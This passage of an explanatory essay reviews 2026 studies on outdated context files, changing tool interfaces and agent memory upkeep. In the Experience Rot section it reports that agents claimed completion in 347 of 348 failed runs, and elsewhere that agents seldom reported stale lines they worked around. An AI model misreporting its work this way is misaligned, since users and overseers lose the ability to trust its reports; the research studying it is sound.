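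Two exceptions in Xu and Wu's results may support this explanation. Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about how to represent money and how to handle configuration. Programmers widely prefer whole cents to floating-point amounts, and a model may strongly favor them too. The file called for whole cents in some runs and floating-point amounts in others, so a model that always chose whole cents would match it about half the time. Separate results for each direction would show whether this happened. Such knowledge is still weak protection, since the agents that followed STYLE.md used floating-point amounts when the file called for them.

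### Stale lines from real repositories

The conflicts so far were artificial. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) instead used three instruction-file lines that had become outdated in active open-source projects. One gave a test command for a folder that developers had since moved, one gave the old location of a piece of code, and one described how to add a component, starting in a folder that had also moved. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both running in Claude Code, fixed small bugs that the researchers had planted. The researchers left the stale line in place, deleted it or corrected it. They used 22 tasks with several repeats, for a total of 732 runs.

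| Outdated line | Left in place: runs that used the old path | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Location of code | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |
| Procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

The outdated location did no harm because none of the tasks required that file. The number of stale lines in a repository can therefore be a poor guide to the trouble they cause, since an outdated test command affects almost every task and an outdated location may matter only once a year.

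The agents fixed nearly every bug, whatever the state of the line. A wrong path is easier to recover from than a wrong convention, because the agent can see that the folder is missing and search for the new one. Recovery took a median of two further tool calls. Sonnet used 7.8 calls per run with the outdated test command and 5.8 with the correct one. Mehtiyev and colleagues treat this difference as exploratory and found no clear difference for Haiku.

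The test command also failed in a way that was easy to miss. The old folder no longer existed, so the command ran no tests and ended with an error. But the agents had passed its output through a second program that shortens long text, and the shell returned that program's success status instead of the error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check of the bug fix tested nothing. All 40 runs later ran real tests, but an agent that stopped after the first check would have delivered unverified code, and the missing tests would have been as easy to overlook as the Boston hospital's missing alerts.

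Correcting a line worked better than deleting it. Without a test command, Sonnet needed as many calls as it did with the outdated one, because it had to work out how to run the tests. With the procedure deleted, agents sometimes guessed the old folder from the layout of the code. The advice to delete outdated conventions therefore doesn't apply to every kind of line, especially when a correction takes only a minute.

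The agents did not correct a context file in any of the 732 runs. In 133 runs, an agent used an outdated path while the stale line was in place, but it mentioned the problem in its final reply in only 21 of them. The agents had been asked only to fix a bug, so this is their default behavior and not a limit on what they can do. Still, an agent can work around the same outdated line in session after session without the maintainers hearing about it.

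### Values that change after the agent reads them

An agent can also rely on outdated information when every file is correct, as in Liu and colleagues' example of the free-shipping threshold that changed after the agent had read it. To measure how often this happens, they adapted 40 questions from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from several documents. Each test had four steps:

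1. The researchers changed a fact in one of the documents, such as a name or a date.
2. The agent read the altered document.
3. A program immediately restored the original text.
4. The agent answered, and the researchers compared its answer with the one the original text supported.

All three models answered all 40 questions correctly when nobody altered the documents. With the alterations, their results depended on what the system did after the restoration:

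| What the system did | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Told the agent that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Made the agent view the exact changes before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Corrected or removed the old reading | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A notice helped mainly when it led the agent to read again. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it read a file after the notice, but in only 6 of the 22 where it didn't.

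The last row shows Concord, the remedy that Liu and colleagues propose. Concord records which file each reading came from and watches for edits. If an edit is small, it replaces the old text in the model's input. For a larger edit, it removes the old text and makes the agent reread the file. Across the three models, Concord used 46% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) than making the agent view the changes.

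The perfect scores show that removing the old reading is enough to solve the problem in this test. Ordinary work would be harder because the prototype detects only edits made through one particular tool, so it would miss a change that a colleague made in another program. It also doesn't correct summaries, plans or decisions that the agent has already based on the old value. If an agent had noted "orders of 60 don't get free shipping", the note would remain after Concord updated the threshold.

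Agents that operate business software also have difficulty when information changes after they have read it. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on booking clinic appointments when the location of a session changed after the model had seen it. The model completed none of 16 bookings correctly when the confirmation page gave no further information, 2 of 16 when the page included a reminder and a link to the original record, and 15 of 16 when the page also showed the current location.

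In a second task, an insurance policy's reimbursement limit changed before the agent approved a claim. Opus 5 got all ten claims right without help because it looked up the policy again. Claude Sonnet 5 got one right without help and nine when the approval page showed the current policy. The wording of the instructions may explain why Opus 5 rechecked the policy but not the clinic's location. The insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at the time of approval, while the clinic instructions contained no similar hint.

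### Tool calls that used to work

An agent's own successes can become outdated too. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on small calendar, task-list and mail services. (Zhen Xu, the lead author, is not the Xu who studied the 40 Python projects.) An agent first completed a task, such as scheduling a meeting. The service then changed one detail of its interface without notice, and the agent received a similar task. In one case the calendar renamed the field for participants from "attendees" to "guests". It still accepted requests that used the old name, but saved the meeting without any participants.

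The clearest comparison comes from tasks in which the meaning of a number had changed, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest, and the documentation didn't explain the scale. Agents with no earlier experience succeeded in 63% of these tasks, partly by guessing. Agents with experience of the current version succeeded in all of them, while agents with experience of the old version succeeded in 23%.

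Agents with outdated experience succeeded in only 49% of tasks even when the tool's current definition listed the new field names or values. In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agents told the user that the task was done. Success fell with more practice, from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten.

Models differ in how persistently they repeat old calls. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) changes some of an agent's commands partway through a task. In its tests, Qwen 3.6 27B made an average of 3.67 outdated calls per task and Gemini 3.5 Flash made 0.93. Adding a memory reduced both averages but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 2.38 to 2.76.

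Xu and colleagues also tried several ways to raise the success rate, which was 46% with complete documentation. Announcing that the service had changed raised it only to 50%. An instruction to check the documentation raised it to 99% when placed at the end of the user's request, but lowered it to 29% when placed in the system prompt. So a model won't necessarily act on an instruction that ranks high in the instruction hierarchy, even when nothing contradicts it.

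When the documentation was incomplete, telling agents to read it barely helped, but having them read back the saved result and correct any mistake raised success from 23% to 69%. With complete documentation, the same check raised success from 46% to 91%. In both cases, agents needed more than twice as many model calls per task as they did with up-to-date experience.

The service itself can make checking easier by returning the saved record after every change, which raised success from 45% to 79%. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a record showing the mistake but did not act on it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) reports the same behavior in other tasks, where agents consistently came across unexpected, relevant information and then ignored it.

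## Who maintains the knowledge, and whether models can do it

Coding agents often work around an outdated line in a context file without correcting or reporting it, so someone has to maintain the file. The strongest objection to comparing agents with expert systems is that this maintenance no longer takes much work. XCON needed a team of trained maintainers, but a developer can ask a model to update a context file.

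### A project with 26,000 lines of context

*Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) gives an unusually detailed first-hand account of upkeep. Vasilopoulos, whose background is mainly in chemistry, used Claude Code to write a multiplayer simulation that grew to 108,256 lines of C# over 70 days of part-time work. Claude Code also wrote most of the 54 context files, which total about 26,200 lines, nearly a quarter of the length of the code. One file of about 660 lines loads in every session, 19 describe specialized agents, and 34 describe individual parts of the program for agents to look up when needed.

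This arrangement failed mainly when specifications went out of date. At least twice, an agent followed an outdated specification and wrote code that conflicted with recent changes. One specification still listed combat statistics as stored fields after the program had begun to compute them, so the agent routed damage calculations through the old code. The result looked correct, and the fault appeared only in testing. Vasilopoulos caught both problems in the same session but had to diagnose them by hand.

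Upkeep took about one to two hours a week. When a code change affected a specification, Vasilopoulos asked the agent to update the specification in the same session, which added about five minutes. A biweekly review of all the files took another 30–45 minutes.

That is far less work than XCON required. But Vasilopoulos worked alone and directed every change, so no colleague could have left a change unreported. The project was also only ten weeks old, whereas XCON became hard to change over several years. Vasilopoulos doesn't report how long the files took to write, so the account can't be used to test the prediction that upkeep eventually takes more work than writing.

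### Few files name an owner

Larger projects can't rely on one person knowing about every change. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,387 instruction files from public repositories. Depending on the format, between 15% and 26% had a section on ownership or contacts. Some of these sections may list contacts for the project rather than the person who keeps the file correct, so the share with a named owner could be lower.

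The typical file had a single author, which is unsurprising given a median of only two recorded changes per file. Most files therefore had an owner of sorts, but many depend on one person who isn't named in them, much like the small expert systems at DuPont that had one developer each.

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues recommend that a designated owner approve changes to the most important sections, using a GitHub feature that assigns reviewers to particular files. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, goes further and asks for five things for every instruction. For the shop's line "Accept refunds up to 30 days after purchase", they might be:

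| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Owner | The customer service manager |
| Reason | The line repeats the shop's published refund terms |
| Failure or outcome it affects | Emails that give customers the wrong deadline |
| Review trigger | Any change to the refund terms |
| Deletion condition | Agents can read the period from the shop's settings |

Weitz gave similar advice about owners in 1990, but for whole expert systems. Doing this for every line is more work, and the new details can also go stale, for example when the manager changes jobs. Jarmak has no measurements showing that the scheme is worth the effort, but describes the kind of drift it is meant to prevent. One of Jarmak's own files contained 35 rules while its header still listed 29, and another had three different counts of the same thing.

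One way to reduce the work is to keep fewer instructions. Jarmak cites two 2026 experiments in which context files did not measurably improve agents' success. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen and colleagues found that the files raised the cost of running the agents by roughly 20%. Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* covered 288 runs and could rule out only effects larger than about 10–15 percentage points, so a smaller benefit is possible. Still, if an agent can easily find something out for itself, deleting the instruction takes less work than keeping it up to date.

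Neither Shanto and colleagues nor Jarmak compared owned files with unowned ones, so their work doesn't test the prediction that text with an owner stays more accurate. Code repositories are also a poor guide to who maintains the help pages and policy documents that a workplace assistant draws on.

Legal responsibility for a chatbot's answers is a separate question from who maintains its knowledge. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger because its website's chatbot had indicated that he could apply for a bereavement discount after traveling, which the airline's policy did not allow. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and held the company responsible for everything on its website, whether from an ordinary page or a chatbot. The tribunal didn't explain why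 the chatbot was wrong, so the case is not evidence about outdated documents.

### Noticing that something has changed

Keeping text current involves four tasks: noticing a change, finding the entries it affects, rewriting them and approving the result. A model could do away with almost all the effort of one task without reducing the effort the others take.

Vasilopoulos's project includes a simple drift detector for the first task. When a session starts, the detector compares recent commits with a list of which source files belong to which part of the system. If the code for a part has changed but its specification hasn't, the detector adds a warning to the agent's input. It doesn't check whether the specification is now wrong, so a harmless cleanup can trigger the same warning as a redesign. It also depends on the list being current, which is an instance of Menzies's recursive maintenance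 problem.

A language model can make a finer judgment. In *Does My README File Need To Be Updated?*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a model decide whether pull requests (sets of proposed changes to a project) required an update to the README. They used 25,511 pull requests from 714 popular repositories. The best version flagged half of the pull requests in which developers had updated the README. At the normal rate of such updates, 28% of its flags would be correct.

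That accuracy is better than it sounds, because fewer than 1% of pull requests include a README update. Let $\pi$ be the share that need one, $R$ the share of those that the model flags, and $F$ the share of all other pull requests that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

With $\pi = 1\%$ and $R = 50\%$, an accuracy of 28% among flagged pull requests means $F$ is about 1.3%. Out of 1,000 pull requests, 10 would need an update. The model would flag about 18, 5 of them correctly. A developer would have 18 pull requests to check instead of 1,000, but would miss half of the necessary updates.

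The real accuracy is probably somewhat higher, because developers forget updates too. Gao and colleagues compared the model's recommendations with later edits for flagged pull requests that had no README update, in 20 repositories. Of the recommendations they could match to a later edit, 21.5% identified something the developers had overlooked, or 6.1% on the strictest reading.

Even a perfect check of code changes would miss some causes of staleness. Gao and colleagues describe how a change at YouTube broke youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, in February 2023. Developers fixed the code the next day but did not publish a new stable release. The README still told users to run an update command, which reported that their broken version was the latest. Over the next three and a half months, 518 of the 670 new problem reports concerned this fault. Gao and colleagues suggest that a check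 on the fix could have caught the problem. But the instructions were misleading mainly because no release followed, which a check on the fix could not have detected.

Gholinejad argues that an agent can detect outdated knowledge about things outside the code only if the entry records its source and the agent can observe changes to that source. For example, if a manager shortens the refund period in a meeting, no commit or pull request records the decision.

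Agents also don't seem to look for outdated text unprompted. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) reports that coding agents changed documentation at a rate of 41.5%, high compared with how often people update code comments. But it found no case of an agent checking a document against the code.

People often learn about a bad instruction from its consequences. Shanto and colleagues found that 48% of updates to GitHub Copilot's instruction files came within 14 days of an agent's pull request that had failed or needed heavy review. This resembles how experts corrected R1 and the ripple-down systems after seeing a specific mistake, though the timing doesn't prove that the pull requests prompted the updates.

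### Finding every affected entry

Someone who knows about a change may still have to update several entries that depend on it. In Shanto and colleagues' sample of popular repositories, 42% of those with instruction files had them in more than one format. When a repository had both AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, the two files covered almost the same topics but shared few headings. The typical overlap (shared items divided by all items) was 0.93 for topics and 0.27 for headings. A developer who searches for the heading "Running tests" could easily miss "Test commands" in the other file.

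Such files do diverge. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic and found that 62 (16%) gave different guidance, although none contradicted each other outright. In Dawarich, a program that records where its user has been, one file contained an instruction to check JavaScript formatting with a tool called Prettier, while the other required Biome. Some differences may be deliberate, since half of the pairs applied to different parts of a project.

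Language models should be good at matching passages about the same thing that use different words. Gao and colleagues' system lists the paragraphs that need changing and explains why. When the reference manager JabRef renamed its browser extension, the system flagged the line in the README that used the old name.

But a README is a single file, and a renamed extension is easy to search for. It is harder to find an indirect dependency, such as the link between the shop's day-25 reminder and the refund period. A model might infer that link if it read the whole context file while checking what the change affects.

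### Rewriting without damaging correct text

Models save the most work in rewriting. In Vasilopoulos's project, updating a specification usually took one or two requests. Claude Code could also write missing specifications. When a search found none for the system that decides which items players receive, the agent read about ten source files and wrote one in a single session.

However, *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes "context collapse", in which a model that rewrites all its accumulated notes at every step compresses them into much shorter summaries and loses useful detail.

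Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested the effect of repeated updates with puzzles from ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes, then had it write notes on the general lessons from the correct solutions and revise them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, GPT-5.4 solved only 53% of the same puzzles with these notes. When it wrote the notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

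A further experiment with GPT-5.4 compared several ways of updating the notes:

| How the model could update its notes | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43% |
| Only add new notes | 50% |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64% |
| Only add new notes, without seeing the old ones | 70% |
| No notes, just the original records | 77% |

The puzzles and their solutions never changed, so none of the notes went out of date. The updates made the notes worse, for example by merging lessons from different kinds of puzzle or dropping the conditions for applying a lesson.

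Stronger models had the same problem when they could manage their notes as they liked. All four that Zhang and colleagues tested did better at first, then fell 10 to 22 percentage points from their peak by step 400. GPT-5.5 ended at 68%, compared with 78% without notes. Claude Sonnet 5 ended at 48%, still better than the 40% it scored without notes, so notes can be useful even after they deteriorate.

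The simple model of staleness assumed that every repair is correct. Suppose instead that each rewrite spoils 5% of the correct entries, and that the model works only from its previous version. After 12 monthly rewrites, the share of entries that are still intact is

$$0.95^{12} \approx 54\%.$$

The 5% is only an illustration, but it shows how small losses add up when nobody can restore what an earlier rewrite removed. The losses would not accumulate this way if the model returned to the original sources each time. Jarmak recommends keeping the original records unedited and rebuilding every summary from them. Jarmak's own memory system works this way, but Jarmak has not compared it with one that rewrites its notes.

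Agents still need summaries even when the originals are kept. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an agent with a size-limited memory recalled 76% of what it was tested on when a model rewrote the memory, and only 14% without rewriting. A summary can also be wrong even if it links to its source. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) describes a system that adds such links so that agents can check a lesson against the run it came from, but an agent still has to make the check.

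For help pages and context files, these results favor small edits over regenerating a whole document. If only the refund period has changed, the model doesn't need to change the paragraph about damaged goods.

### Adding a correction beside the old text

Another option, which may seem safer, is to leave the old text unchanged and add a correction. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, tested this with texts of about 6,000 tokens that each contained one outdated fact, and added a separate sentence giving the current fact. The questions required the model to combine two facts, and Shepard kept only the questions that the model answered correctly from a corrected text and incorrectly from the old one.

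Given a single correction, the model answered about 34% of these questions correctly. When the correction was one of 512 updates on different subjects, the figure fell to 9%, and a search for the most relevant updates raised it only to 24%. Wording mattered more, since a single correction that stated the question it answered worked 93% of the time. But the model also adopted a false value with the same kind of wording 88% of the time, so the wording did not work by helping it recognize the truth.

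Almost all of these results come from one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Newer models handle a mixture of old and new pages better, so the 34% is probably too pessimistic for them. Naming the question also helped in a brief check with one other small model, Qwen3-8B.

This is consistent with the puzzle experiments, in which adding notes worked better than rewriting them. The old puzzle notes were based on correct solutions, while Shepard's texts contained a false statement. The sensible rule is to replace what has become false and leave the rest unchanged.

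Replacing a sentence takes little work only if the model reads the text again for each question. Shepard mainly studied precomputed memory, in which a system saves a model's internal representation of a text to avoid that repeated processing. Changing the original text doesn't change the saved version, so someone has to rebuild it.

Shepard built one kind of precomputed memory, a compressed version that needs training, from one patient's medical record, then added 13 more records one at a time. Some updates trained the memory only on the new record, while others also repeated some or all of the training material from earlier records.

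| Method | Correct answers after 13 updates | Cost of the last update, compared with starting again |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 35.0% | None |
| Train on the new record only | 37.5% | About one fifteenth |
| Also repeat half of the earlier material | 51.8% | About half |
| Also repeat all of the earlier material | 52.5% | 6% more |
| Start again with all the records | 46.4% | Same |

The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 10 percentage points or more, so the last three methods may be equally good. The least demanding method achieved almost nothing, and the least demanding effective one took about half as much work as starting again. These results come from one small model and one set of records, but they show that a saved processed copy can be harder to edit than plain text.

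### Approving the result

Approval matters more when rewriting is easy, because a model can now produce plausible changes faster than anyone can check them. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied 2,870 pull requests that changed agents' instruction files in repositories with more than 100 stars. In about 72% of them, nobody raised a substantive point about the instructions. Reviewers often discussed the code in the same pull request and ignored the instruction file. The share among all such pull requests is probably higher, because the sample included only those with at least one comment from someone other than the pull request's author.

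Yang and colleagues then tested whether AI reviewers could find the concerns that people had raised. Three coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Claude Code, reviewed 446 of the pull requests with access to the whole repository. Yang and colleagues had confirmed 1,912 concerns in these pull requests, and the agents found between 1.3% and 3.9% of them. Each agent found four or five of the 69 concerns about outdated content.

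An agent got credit only for raising the same concern as a person, so other valid problems it found didn't count. Nearly a third of Codex's reviews were also very short and did not engage with the instructions, and a specific request to look for outdated statements might have produced better results. But Yang and colleagues cite a benchmark for ordinary code, c-CRAB, on which single tools found 20–32% of the problems. Instruction files seem much harder to review, at least with the standard review commands.

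One of the agents' mistakes shows how hard it is to judge whether information is current. A file correctly named Java 21 as the latest version with long-term support, but both Codex and Claude Code flagged this as wrong and gave Java 25 instead. Yang and colleagues treat this as an invented fact. However, Java 25 did become a long-term support version in September 2025, so the models may have checked an older file against newer facts.

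Faster agents also leave less time to check each change. Gholinejad models this by assuming that agents make $r$ changes a week and people can review at most $c$ of them. Each change relies on $k$ entries, each of which is stale with probability $s$, and a reviewer catches a change based on a stale entry with probability $d$. The number of such changes that get through is

$$E = r\,\big[1-(1-s)^k\big]\,(1-\rho d), \qquad \rho = \min(1, c/r).$$

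With Gholinejad's illustrative values of $s = 5\%$, $k = 5$ and $d = 80\%$, and people able to review 100 changes a week, about 5 changes that rely on a stale entry get through if agents make 100 changes a week. If agents make 300, about 50 get through. Tripling the output raises the number that get through elevenfold because people can then review only a third of the changes. Not every change that relies on a stale entry is wrong, so these numbers are upper limits on the resulting errors.

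The objection that models make upkeep little work is right about rewriting and partly right about the tasks before it. Models can narrow down which code changes need attention and which paragraphs to check, though they miss many cases. There is little sign yet that they can replace a knowledgeable person for approval.

Models help most when the evidence of a change is in the repository. When a shop shortens its refund period, a model can draft the new help page in seconds, but only after someone tells it about the change and which purchases keep the old terms.
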